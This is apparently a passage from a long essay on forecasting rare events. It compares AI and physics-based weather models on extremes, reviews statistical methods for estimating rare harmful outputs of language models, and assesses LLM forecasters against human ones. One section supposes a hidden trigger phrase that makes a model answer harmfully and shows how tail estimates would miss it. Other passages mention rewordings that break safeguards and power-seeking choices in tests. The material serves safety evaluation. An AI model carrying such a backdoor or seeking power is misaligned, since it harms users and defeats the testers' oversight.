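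The deletion also removed a quarter of the data. To check that the smaller training set did not cause any failure, Sun and colleagues trained a control version on an equally small set that kept the strong cyclones. Two other versions lacked the strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, the western Pacific or the North Atlantic, and a fifth version was trained on all the data. They trained each version five times from different random starting points, for a total of 25 models.

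Sun and colleagues then tested the models on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, all with pressures below 970 hectopascals. The models trained on all the data and the control models forecast these storms fairly well, though somewhat too weak. The models that had seen no strong cyclones forecast pressures barely below 980 hectopascals. When started from a storm already stronger than any in their training data, these models forecast that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, they forecast a Category 3 storm instead of a Category 5 one, and nothing in the forecasts indicated that they were unreliable. The usual scores did not reveal the problem either, because all versions forecast global weather about equally well.

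The models trained without strong cyclones from only one basin did much better. They forecast that every tested cyclone in that basin would strengthen, and for many storms the forecast pressure fell well below 970 hPa. In the western Pacific, they did about as well as the fully trained models on three of the 13 storms. They had apparently learned something from strong cyclones in other basins that also applied to the ones they had not seen.

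Strong storms from outside the tropics did not help, although the training data contained many with pressures as low as those of a Category 5 cyclone. According to Sun and colleagues, this is because tropical cyclones get their energy from the heat released when water vapour condenses, while mid-latitude storms get theirs from temperature contrasts in the atmosphere. Pressure and wind are also less closely related in mid-latitude storms.

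### Record heat, cold and wind

Most AI weather models are newer than FourCastNet, and heat or wind might be easier to extrapolate than cyclones. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. It counted an event as a record if it was more extreme than anything observed at the same place in the same calendar month from 1979 to 2017. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. There were far fewer independent events, because one heatwave can break records at many neighbouring places.

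Over the whole year, GraphCast and Fuxi forecast temperature better than HRES at most lead times, and all three AI models forecast wind better. On record-breaking events alone, HRES had smaller errors than any of them at almost every lead time. The AI models forecast hot records too cool and cold records too warm, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Because scoring only record-breaking events can reward models that exaggerate, Zhang and colleagues also examined the cases in which a forecast itself exceeded the old record, and HRES did better there too.

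Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, replied that the comparison was unfair. The AI models that Zhang and colleagues tested each give a single forecast and are trained to minimise squared error, which leads them to forecast the average of the possible outcomes. If there is an even chance of 34 or 40 degrees, the best forecast by that measure is 37, which misses a record of 40 even when the model has the probabilities right. HRES simulates one possible course of the weather, so it can forecast 40.

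Wessel and colleagues therefore compared ensembles, which can show both possibilities. They tested two AI ensembles, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on land temperatures in 2022. They also included a version of the physics-based ensemble corrected by regression on past forecasts. The first two columns of results are for three days ahead, and the last covers ranges from half a day to five days:

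| Ensemble | Brier skill for heat records, relative to raw physics-based ensemble | Records observed for each one forecast | Records hotter than every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based, raw | 0% | 1.48 | 39–45% |
| Physics-based, corrected | 14% | 0.72 | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | about 0.95 | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 0.97 | 9–17% |

Heat records occurred 48% more often than the uncorrected physics-based ensemble predicted, while the AI ensembles were close to calibrated. After correction, the physics-based ensemble predicted too many records.

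The ranking depends partly on which dataset supplies the outcomes, as it did in ECMWF's tests of AIFS ENS. ECMWF's operational analysis, which Wessel and colleagues used for the table, contained 795,818 heat records in 2022. The older reanalysis contained 622,799, and only 317,268 appeared in both. For records three days ahead, the AI ensembles had worse Brier scores than the physics-based ensemble when scored against the reanalysis, but they again had better scores, by 7% to 10%, when scored against measurements from 5,778 weather stations. The choice of dataset matters much less for ordinary weather.

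The reply by Wessel and colleagues weakens the claim that physics-based models forecast records better, but it does not rule out that AI models have trouble extrapolating, because they tested only one variable in one year. Local records are also an easier test than the deleted cyclones, because a temperature never before recorded in London may have occurred in Seville. A model that can apply what it learned in one place to another could forecast the London record without going beyond its training data.

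The newer models have improved more at forecasting a tropical cyclone's position than its strength. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested AI ensembles on 178 storms. For about 90% of the 41 storms compared from 2025, FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, gave better probabilities for the storm's position than the physics-based ensemble did. But FGN and GenCast, the model behind WeatherGen, both underestimated peak winds, while the physics-based ensemble's average error in peak wind stayed below 10%. Position is easier to forecast because the broad winds that steer a cyclone are not rare.

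### What physical equations add

A physics-based model applies the same equations to weak and strong storms. Above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, for example, the pull of low pressure towards the centre of a cyclone approximately balances the effects of the wind's curved path and the Earth's rotation. For air moving at speed *V* at a distance *r* from the centre,

inward pull = *V*²/*r* + *fV*,

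where *f* depends on latitude. If the pressure falls more steeply than in any storm on record, the equation still gives a wind speed. A model fitted to past storms has no such guide beyond the range of its data. In the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*, Zhang describes the AI models as behaving "as if they had an implicit ceiling" near the values already observed, and notes that the laws of physics impose no such ceiling.

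Physics-based models can forecast unprecedented events, but the probabilities they give may still be wrong. At least 39% of the heat records in 2022 were hotter than every run of the raw physics-based ensemble. These models also contain fitted parts, such as ECMWF's retuned setting for the water that trees release. Adding a physical law to an AI model might not be enough either. FourCastNet's winds and pressures were out of balance near the centre of cyclones whether or not its training had included strong ones, so Sun and colleagues think the main problem was the lack of strong cyclones in the training data.

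Simulations could supply such examples. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) lists adding simulated extremes to the training data among the possible remedies. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. Their weather model then produced a storm that turned west towards the United States, as Hurricane Sandy had in 2012, with a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's. This shows that such a storm is plausible, but to estimate how often one would occur, researchers would have to simulate many years of weather. The estimate would depend on how well the simulator represents storms that nobody has observed.

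### Rare behaviours of language models

Nobody has comparable equations for how a language model behaves, so forecasts of its rare failures have to rely on fitted patterns. These forecasts are needed because of the scale at which models are used. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that events that never occurred during development are likely to become prominent once a model is in use.

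In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from questions that nearly caused a failure. A model chooses its answers partly at random, so a dangerous question that it almost always refuses may still have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer. They call this chance the question's *elicitation probability*. For a particular harmful sentence, researchers can calculate it directly from the model's output probabilities, without sampling a million answers. Two questions that both appear safe in a test can therefore have very different elicitation probabilities.

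The method converts each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*). It then fits a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test, plotted against the logarithm of the fraction of questions that score at least as high. Extending the line gives a forecast of the highest elicitation probability among a larger number of questions. This amounts to fitting a generalised Pareto tail to the scores with the shape parameter fixed at zero. Suppose that one question in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has at least one in 10,000. If the line is straight, each tenfold increase in the number of questions divides −ln *p* by 1.5. The forecast for the most dangerous of 100,000 questions is therefore about 1.7%, far higher than any probability in the test.

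Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 chemical and biological substances, using several Claude models. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 questions. The average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, so some of the others must have missed by far more than a factor of 50. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

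Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer when each question is asked once. Their forecasts from 1,000 questions for sets of up to 500,000 were off by a factor of about 20 on average. The larger sets were a weaker test than they appear, because the researchers generated only 100,000 questions for each substance and drew from them repeatedly. In a different experiment, they forecast how often a developer's instructions would lead a model to choose a misaligned action, such as seeking power, in a multiple-choice question. Those forecasts were off by a factor of about 11 on average.

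Errors of this size equal or exceed the tenfold gap between the AI forecaster and the sceptic. The forecasts also covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of questions. Going from a test of 1,000 questions to a billion, which is fewer than widely used models receive in a day, is a millionfold increase.

One weakness was that Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, although a model could give the same instructions in many different words. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the probability of any harmful answer, using another language model to judge which answers are harmful. They alter the target model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often. They then weight each harmful answer by

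probability under the original model / probability under the altered model,

and average the weights over all the answers, counting harmless ones as zero. If the original model would give a particular answer with probability 0.00001 and the altered model with probability 0.01, the answer counts as one thousandth of a failure. Statisticians call this *importance sampling*.

The method found failure rates of about 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples. By the rule of three, 500 ordinary samples without a failure could show only that the rate was below about 1 in 167. Angell and colleagues checked their estimates by sampling 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests, and most of the estimates agreed well. But 10,000 answers can't confirm much smaller rates, and one of their estimates, 5 in a trillion, was too small to check by ordinary sampling at all. Judging errors also matter more when failures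 are rare. If the judge wrongly marked one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful, its mistakes could outnumber the real failures.

Small changes in wording greatly changed the failure rate of the model Phi-4. The rate was about one in a million for one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but 19% for the most dangerous of 25 rewordings. Someone trying to break the model's safeguards might search for that rewording, but finding it would not show how common such wordings are. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also distinguishes finding a failure from estimating its probability.

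Angell and colleagues therefore tried to forecast the risk from questions they had not tested. If *F* is the share of tested questions with a failure rate at or below some limit, the chance that at least one of *n* new questions exceeds the limit is

1 − *F*ⁿ.

One study randomly divided 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests, used 30% of them to forecast the risk in the other 70%, and found that the forecast was reliable. This was an easy test because the second group was little more than twice the size of the first, and almost every request would have had rewordings in both. Real users will also ask about subjects that none of the 309 requests covered.

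### When the rare event has a different cause

The flood engineer's estimates, the AI weather model and the forecasts of language-model failures all depend on rare events coming from the same process as common ones. The experiment with deleted cyclones tests this assumption most directly. The models learned something about unseen cyclones from cyclones in another ocean, which have the same cause, but nothing useful from equally deep storms with a different cause.

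A good fit to the common events does not show that the assumption is true. Suppose rain alone would bring the river above six metres once in 1,000 years, but a dam upstream has a 1 in 500 chance of failing each year, which would cause an eight-metre flood. The river would then exceed six metres about three times in 1,000 years. There is a 92% chance that the dam did not fail during the 40 years of records. If it didn't, the engineer's curve could fit every recorded flood perfectly and still understate the risk threefold. A longer record containing only rain floods would narrow the estimate's margin of error but would not correct the understatement.

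The same thing can happen with a language model. In the example above, the straight line gave the most dangerous of 100,000 questions an elicitation probability of 1.7%. Suppose one question in 100,000 also contains a phrase that triggers a hidden fault, and the model then gives a harmful answer 90% of the time. A test of 1,000 questions has a 99% chance of containing no such phrase, in which case the ten highest scores would all come from ordinary lapses and the line would look just as straight. A million questions would contain about ten triggers and produce about nine harmful answers from this fault alone. Angell and colleagues' method could also miss the fault if their alteration makes the model less likely to refuse but does not activate the trigger.

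Jones and colleagues assume that test questions and real ones come from the same distribution, but acknowledge that attackers may adapt and that people may use models in new ways. A change in the model's task can also introduce new causes of failure. For example, more precise estimates of the failures OpenAI already tested for would not have revealed the new ones that appeared when its staff used the long-task model.

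Analysts can reduce this problem by estimating each known cause separately, as the Reactor Safety Study did. The engineer can inspect the dam and add the chance that it fails to the chance of a flood from rain. AI developers can search for hidden triggers and test models on the tasks people will give them. The estimate will still leave out any cause nobody has thought of.

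## The record of language-model forecasters

A language-model forecaster is a system built on a large language model that gathers information and states probabilities for events. To estimate the chance that a dam will fail, for example, it can read inspection reports and look up how often similar dams have failed. Like an engineer inspecting the dam, it can try to use evidence that records of past floods don't contain, and it can attempt this kind of forecast for almost any question that can be put into words. Such systems now compete with skilled human forecasters on questions about elections, prices, court cases and wars. Most of these questions are resolved within months, so the systems have a record that can be checked, but few of the events are as rare as a dam failure.

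### From a question to a probability

In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) asked several language models whether the International Monetary Fund's board would complete its second review of a loan to Pakistan between 15 October and 31 December 2025. A forecasting system usually starts by searching the web and also looks for a base rate, such as the share of earlier reviews that the board completed in a period of that length. If the share were 70%, news that Pakistan had already agreed terms with the Fund's staff would raise the probability, and news of a missed budget target would lower it.

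A language model's answer varies from one run to the next, so most systems run each question several times. If five runs give 74%, 80%, 82%, 85% and 95%, the system might submit the median, 82%. The forecasting platform Metaculus enters simple bots of this kind in its own tournaments. Metaculus prompts the model to consider how much time is left, what would happen if nothing changed, and how each outcome might come about.

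More elaborate systems divide up the work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes one from the company Cassi AI. The system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for each, and discards old or irrelevant pages. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and produces the final probability. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, thinks speed is the main advantage of these systems. His *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) describes how Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board's documents. Such a system can look up a historical frequency when a person short of time would have to rely on judgement.

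Repeated runs remove only part of the error. If the error of each run has variance *σ*², and the errors of any two runs have correlation *ρ*, the average of *n* runs has an error variance of

*σ*² × [*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*].

If the errors of different runs have a correlation of 0.6, averaging five runs reduces the error variance by 32%, and no number of runs can reduce it by more than 40%. The remaining error comes from what the runs share, such as news articles and training data. Combining models from different companies can lower the correlation, but this helps only if the added models are good enough. In a Metaculus tournament in summer 2026, a team of the ten best bots almost matched a team of professionals, while a team of all 274 bots did much worse.

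Some developers finish by applying a statistical correction fitted to the system's earlier forecasts and their outcomes, similar to the corrections weather services use. Developers disagree about whether this helps.

### Training on settled questions

Just as weather forecasts are corrected against observations, developers can adjust a language model itself by training it on questions whose answers are available to them but not to the model. The model attempts each question several times, and each attempt is scored with a proper scoring rule. Training then changes the model's weights to make the reasoning behind the better-scoring attempts more likely.

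Training on a single question can reward an inaccurate probability. Suppose the evidence supported a 60% chance, the event happened, and three attempts gave 40%, 60% and 90%. Their Brier scores are 0.36, 0.16 and 0.01, so training favours the overconfident attempt. When a similar event fails to happen, the 90% attempt scores 0.81 and training favours lower forecasts. These effects balance at the right probability only over many questions, so developers want thousands of questions on varied subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that one company, Torchcast, already uses models it trained itself alongside commercial ones.

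The order of the training questions also matters. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model that learns who won an election can use that answer when it later trains on a question about who would win the earlier party primary. Putting the questions in date order removes this shortcut, but Paleka and colleagues think it still doesn't imitate forecasting further ahead.

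Developers can also change a model's instructions or research without changing its weights. Bosse and colleagues at the forecasting company FutureSearch tested one such change on 500 questions. For each question, an AI agent wrote three to five sub-questions. GPT-5 researched these and gave a probability for each, and Gemini 3 Pro used the results in its final forecast. The Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132.

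The whole improvement came from calibration. The reliability term fell from 0.026 to 0.008, while resolution worsened slightly, from 0.091 to 0.083. In that respect the sub-questions worked like the statistical correction of a weather model. Two details of the study weaken the evidence for the improvement a little. When Bosse and colleagues resampled the questions at random, the new method scored better in 94.4% of the samples, just short of the usual 95% standard. The new method also had the advantage that the research for its sub-questions took place two days later and could include newer information.

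A developer who tries many changes on the same questions will find some that appear to work. Suppose 20 changes have no effect, and the result for each varies by chance about as much as the result of this experiment. The best of the 20 would appear to improve the Brier score by about 0.011 on average, more than the sub-questions did. The developer has to test the chosen change on new questions to find out whether the improvement was real.

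### Why hindcasts leak

Developers would like to test language-model forecasters by rerunning them on past questions, but information from after the supposed date of the forecast often reaches the models. This limits the ability to wipe a bot's memory and rerun it, which the Hindustan Times describes as something no human forecaster can match. A weather service can rerun a physics-based model on a date in 1998 without this problem because it controls everything the model receives.

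Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese organisation that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and restricted the results to January to September of that year. The search engine returned a page dated 14 January 2024 that highlighted the prize. A system asked in a hindcast to forecast the winner could have read the answer there. Such leaks can occur because website owners update pages without changing the date, and because old articles carry new comments and sidebars.

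Filters can discard pages that plainly describe later events, but the ranking of the remaining pages can also reveal what happened later. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results restricted to before December 2018, the city's Institute of Virology featured prominently. The institute became famous only during the pandemic, and the researchers suspect that later events influenced the search engine's ranking.

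The model may also have learned the outcome in training, before it runs any search. Developers publish a date when a model's knowledge is supposed to end, but only as guidance to users. One version of GPT-4o had a stated cutoff of October 2023 and normally denied knowledge of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When its instructions gave the cutoff as November, it supplied the date of the meeting, 15 November. This isn't conclusive, because the model could have guessed from press discussion in October of a possible visit. Paleka and colleagues recommend using only events after the model's release, or at least leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff.

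The choice of questions can reveal answers even if neither the model nor the search engine contains later information. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a tester in 2025 kept only questions that already had an answer. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could be settled by 2025 only if the answer was "no". A forecaster can infer this from the date of the test. Paleka and colleagues found that the answers to at least 3.8% of the questions in one published test set, and at least 10% in another, could be inferred from dates in this way.

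Some researchers write the questions after the events, from news reports. One test set included a question about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this unless it had happened. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the questions in the test set were too specific for anyone to have asked in advance, and even weak classifiers could answer more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions correctly. The test set also included altered versions of questions to produce more "no" answers, but these were just as specific.

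This kind of selection distorts tests of small probabilities the most. News reports cover the one bridge that collapsed and ignore the thousands that stood. A forecaster that accurately gave every bridge a 1 in 10,000 chance of collapse would look badly overconfident on questions drawn from those reports, while one that always predicted collapse would score well.

### How the systems compare with people

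A safer test is to pose questions about events that have not happened yet and score the forecasts once the outcomes are known. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, does this continuously. Half of its questions are "dataset questions", generated automatically from series such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The other half are "market questions", taken from platforms where people bet on or forecast events. The comparison group is superforecasters, people whose past results place them among the best human forecasters.

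In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had probably become as accurate as the superforecasters' median forecast. The announcement doesn't include the total number of questions. A system enters the main ranking 50 days after submitting its forecasts, so the ranking mainly tests forecasts of events in the near future. If the leading system, Cassi's, were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was between 14% and 16%. Cassi's system was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

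The superforecasters had last made forecasts for ForecastBench in 2024, so they and the language models answered different questions. The comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for how hard each set of questions was. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a commercial interest in the question, disputes the result. Its *Not So Fast* argues that many of the market questions resemble dataset questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, and asks whether the leading systems merely copy market prices. The Forecasting Research Institute had earlier found a correlation of 0.994 between market prices and the forecasts of one model, GPT-4.5. Copying would matter for safety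 decisions because a system that copies a good market would match skilled people on ForecastBench but have nothing to copy when a company asks about a catastrophe on which nobody has placed a bet.

AI systems also did well in the Metaculus Cup for summer 2026, which ran for about four months and ended on 5 September. They took first, second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants, the first time an AI had won. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a season has about fifty questions, and luck plays a large part. The order of the leading entrants was still changing in the last two weeks; on 20 August, AI systems held first, fourth and fifth place.

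The Cup is a weaker comparison of bots with human forecasters than its prestige suggests. The human entrants were not necessarily the best forecasters available, and entrants earned more points the longer their forecasts were the most accurate, which favours a bot that can check the news at all hours. De Neufville compares the results to an exhibition match. With so few questions, bold guesses can also score well by luck. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who thinks an election is evenly balanced but answers every related question as if one candidate were certain to win. This produces an excellent score half the time, so in a competition with many entrants, somebody who guessed this way and was lucky is likely to finish near the top.

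Metaculus's bot tournaments provide a more careful comparison, because the same questions go to a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. In the spring 2026 tournament, the teams had 99 questions in common, whose answers arrived between January and May, and the organisers hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots could not copy them. On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is

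100 × ln(bots' probability of what happened / professionals' probability of what happened).

The bots' average score per question against the professionals was −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025, which means that the professionals typically gave the actual outcome about 22% more probability than the bots did. The average rose to −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which Metaculus published on 1 December, reports an average of −0.26 for the summer tournament, so the professionals still led. They also took the top four places when Wilson ranked people and bots individually.

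Most questions in these tests are about whether something will happen, but a company deciding whether to release a system needs to know what will happen *if* it does. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that an earlier test by the Forecasting Research Institute found AI forecasters significantly worse on such conditional questions. A new test was under way.

### A small gap is not proof of equality

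The professionals' lead in the summer tournament had a *p*-value of 0.935, meaning that if the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points in either direction 93.5% of the time. This is not the probability that the teams are equally good. A tournament with only three questions could also produce a high *p*-value, because it would provide too little evidence to show a difference of any ordinary size.

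A *p*-value of 0.935 puts the 0.26-point gap about 0.08 standard errors from zero, so the standard error is about 0.26/0.08, or 3.2 points. The 95% interval for the bots' average score therefore runs from roughly −6.6 to +6.0. This rules out a 20-point deficit like the one in 2025, which is evidence that the bots improved, but either the professionals or the bots could still be better by about six points.

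To show that two forecasters are equivalent, evaluators must decide how large a difference would matter, then collect enough data to rule out anything larger. If they choose one point, the margin of error would have to shrink from about 6.3 points to 1, which takes about 40 times as many questions. If the summer tournament was about the same size as the spring one, that means roughly 4,000 questions.

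Even a one-point margin would be too wide to reveal serious errors about rare catastrophes. Suppose the bots and the professionals are equally good, except that the bots give a 1 in 1,000 chance to events whose true chance is 1 in 100. This mistake lowers the bots' score by about 1.4 points on average for each such question. If one question in ten is like this, their average score across all questions falls by 0.14 points, which no tournament of this size could detect. Two forecasters could therefore have nearly the same score on Metaculus even if one gives a catastrophe ten times the probability that the other does.

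### Calibration, especially near zero

Rankings combine calibration with resolution, so a high place does not show that a system's probabilities can be taken at face value. Bosse and colleagues report the two separately for five combinations of models, all from 2025, on 1,499 questions about events in the last quarter of that year:

| Model that made the forecast | Brier score | Reliability term (lower is better) | Resolution (higher is better) |
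|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.134 | 0.013 | 0.085 |
| GPT-5 | 0.149 | 0.018 | 0.076 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.155 | 0.015 | 0.067 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.165 | 0.022 | 0.063 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.179 | 0.026 | 0.054 |

About 29% of the events happened, so forecasting 29% for every event would have scored 0.207. All the models did better than that. GPT-5 Mini was slightly better calibrated than GPT-5 but less accurate overall, because it was worse at separating likely events from unlikely ones.

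A reliability term of 0.013 means a typical gap of about 11 percentage points between the stated probability and the observed frequency. This penalty for miscalibration was 15% of the resolution for the best model and nearly half for the worst, compared with about a tenth in the US rain forecasts that Bickel and colleagues examined. Every model gave "yes" too high a probability on average, with mean forecasts between 37% and 42%. One cause may be that big institutions' announced plans take longer than expected. Bosse and colleagues noticed that when a question asked whether such a plan would happen within three months, the answer was almost always "no".

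These figures provide little evidence about the accuracy of probabilities below 5%. Bosse and colleagues sorted the forecasts into ten groups to measure calibration. If the groups were equally wide, a forecast of 1% shared a group with a forecast of 9%. Only a small fraction of the forecasts were below 2% or above 98%. Test designers have good reason to avoid very unlikely events, because they rarely help to distinguish between forecasters, and Bosse and colleagues list "non-extreme base rate" among the qualities they want in a question. Such a test can measure general forecasting ability efficiently, but it hardly tests the probabilities that matter most in a safety case.

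Including a larger share of low-probability forecasts would not quickly show whether those probabilities are accurate. By the rule of three, if a model gave a 1% chance to each of 100 unrelated events and none of them happened, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. De Neufville observes that AI forecasters are sometimes too confident in their reasoning. For unlikely events, overconfidence means stating probabilities that are too low, and a few dozen forecasts of 1% would seldom reveal it.

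Correcting errors in forecasts of common events could make forecasts of rare events worse. Suppose a system forecasts 42% for events that happen 29% of the time, and its developer corrects this by multiplying the odds of every forecast by 0.57. The correction also lowers a 1% forecast to 0.57%, and a 1 in 1,000 forecast to about 1 in 1,750. If the system's forecasts for rare events were already too low, the correction increases the error, and the forecasts used to fit the correction would have contained almost no evidence about whether they were too low for rare events.

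### When the recorded answer is wrong

Tests with thousands of questions need an inexpensive way to find out what happened. Bosse and colleagues also used AI agents for this. Their system wrote 14,073 questions from 2,500 news articles and company forecasts, then kept 1,499 of them. Three months later, three copies of an agent built on Gemini 3 Pro searched the web for each answer, and a fourth agent, built on Claude Opus 4.5, examined the 131 questions they disagreed on.

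An expert forecaster then checked 100 of the answers by hand and found four errors. One "yes" should have been "no", one "no" should have been "yes", and two questions should have been thrown out because the required data were unavailable. Bosse and colleagues estimate the system's error rate at 4.9%, with a 95% range of 1.6% to 9.8%.

That is good enough for many purposes. Suppose 5% of all answers are reversed at random. Events that really happen 60% of the time would appear to happen 59% of the time:

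0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.59.

But events that really happen 1% of the time would appear to happen nearly 6% of the time:

0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.059.

A perfectly calibrated forecaster would seem to have understated the risk sixfold. Events with a true chance of 1 in 1,000 would appear to happen 5.1% of the time, compared with 5.9% for events ten times as likely.

Assuming that 5% of the answers are randomly reversed is pessimistic, since half the errors in the sample were questions that should have been thrown out. For rare events, the most important error is recording a "yes" when the event did not happen. The expert found one such case among roughly 70 questions whose true answer was "no", a rate of about 1.4%. Even that rate would make a 1% risk look like 2.4%. Because the estimate rests on a single error, the true rate could be anywhere from below 0.1% to nearly 8%.

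Such errors could also make the record favour the wrong forecaster. Suppose the AI forecaster gives each of 1,000 unrelated events a 1 in 1,000 chance, the sceptic gives each a 1 in 100 chance, and the AI forecaster is right. If one event happens and the agents record every outcome correctly, the record favours the AI forecaster by about 840 to 1. If the agents also wrongly record ten other events as having happened, an error rate of only 1%, the record favours the sceptic by about 13 million to 1.

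Errors in the other direction are harder to notice. Bosse and colleagues found that the agents had trouble establishing that something did not happen, because finding no reports of an obscure event is weak evidence that it didn't occur. One question asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five names connected with Venezuela to a sanctions list. The Gemini agents got it wrong because they needed to search a database rather than news reports. The absence of reports is much better evidence that a war or a major accident didn't happen.

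Checking an answer by hand took an average of 13 minutes. If agents settled 1,000 questions about 1% risks and recorded 59 as "yes", a person could recheck those 59 in about 13 hours and remove most of the false events. To find real events the agents had missed, the person would also have to check the other 941 answers, which would take about 200 hours, and some of those events might have left no trace online.

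## Whether short-range skill carries over to long-range forecasts

Nobody can score a language-model forecaster's long-range probabilities yet, so people who want to use them are likely to argue from its short-range record. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The forecaster is well calibrated on questions that are settled within months.
2. Long-range questions call on the same abilities.
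3. The regularities in the world that the forecaster relies on will persist.
4. The questions that people can check resemble the ones they can't.
5. So people can trust its long-range forecasts.

A *proxy question* has an answer that evaluators can check, and they use it to judge a forecaster on questions whose answers they can't check. In the argument, short-range questions serve as proxies for long-range ones.

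The premise about calibration is the easiest to test. The best systems now come close to professional forecasters in tournaments, although those results are little evidence of accuracy for probabilities near zero. Some evidence also suggests that skilled forecasters lose accuracy slowly within the first year. Luke Muehlhauser's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* (Open Philanthropy, 2019) gives figures from the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters did no better than chance at picking the more likely answer. Superforecasters did much better than chance, and were about as accurate at 375 days as at 125. But a year is far shorter than the horizons that matter for a sea wall or a risk of extinction.

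### Whether long questions need the same abilities

Short-range and long-range forecasts depend on many of the same facts. To estimate the chance that a country will test a nuclear weapon within one year or within ten, a forecaster needs to know whether it has a weapons programme, whether it feels threatened and what pressure other countries can apply.

*The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* argues that long-range forecasts depend on far more intermediate events than short-range ones, and any of these events could turn out differently. It concludes that the long-range forecasts in one tournament "read more like opinion polls" than predictions. Forecasters can reply that they don't need to trace every path. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) explain why some long-range questions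 may be manageable by comparing forecasters to a structural engineer, who can't say when a house will slide down a hill but can estimate how quickly the risk builds up from the slope, the soil and the foundations.

Short-range questions hardly test whether a forecaster can estimate how risk builds up over time. If the years are independent, an event with a steady 3% chance a year has less than a 1% chance of happening in the next three months, but a 53% chance over 25 years. On three-month questions, a forecaster can do well by assuming that little will change. Bosse and colleagues found that announced plans almost never came about that quickly. A system trained on such questions could learn to expect no change, which would make its forecasts over decades poor.

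### Why few old forecasts can be scored

Evaluators could test the argument directly by finding forecasts from decades ago and comparing them with what happened. Muehlhauser looked for such forecasts because Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, often has to judge what its grants will achieve in ten years or more. He found little he could use.

Many old forecasts were too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without specifying how accurate they had to be. Others were precise, but the records needed to check them no longer matched the question. A 1967 forecast predicted the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but later researchers found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over.

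Most forecasters also gave no probabilities, so Muehlhauser could not measure their calibration. Few studies included a simple reference forecast, which made it hard to tell whether accurate forecasts reflected skill or easy questions. Forecasters often had little reason to try hard, because nobody had planned to check their answers. When one method did better than another, the studies were seldom designed to show why. It was unclear how far any of the results applied to Open Philanthropy's own forecasts.

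Open Philanthropy also commissioned a new study of old long-range forecasts, but its results had some of the same problems. Old forecasts therefore provide little evidence for or against the argument. Anyone making long-range forecasts today should write down a precise question, a probability, a source for the answer and a reference forecast.

### Experts forecasting 25 years ahead

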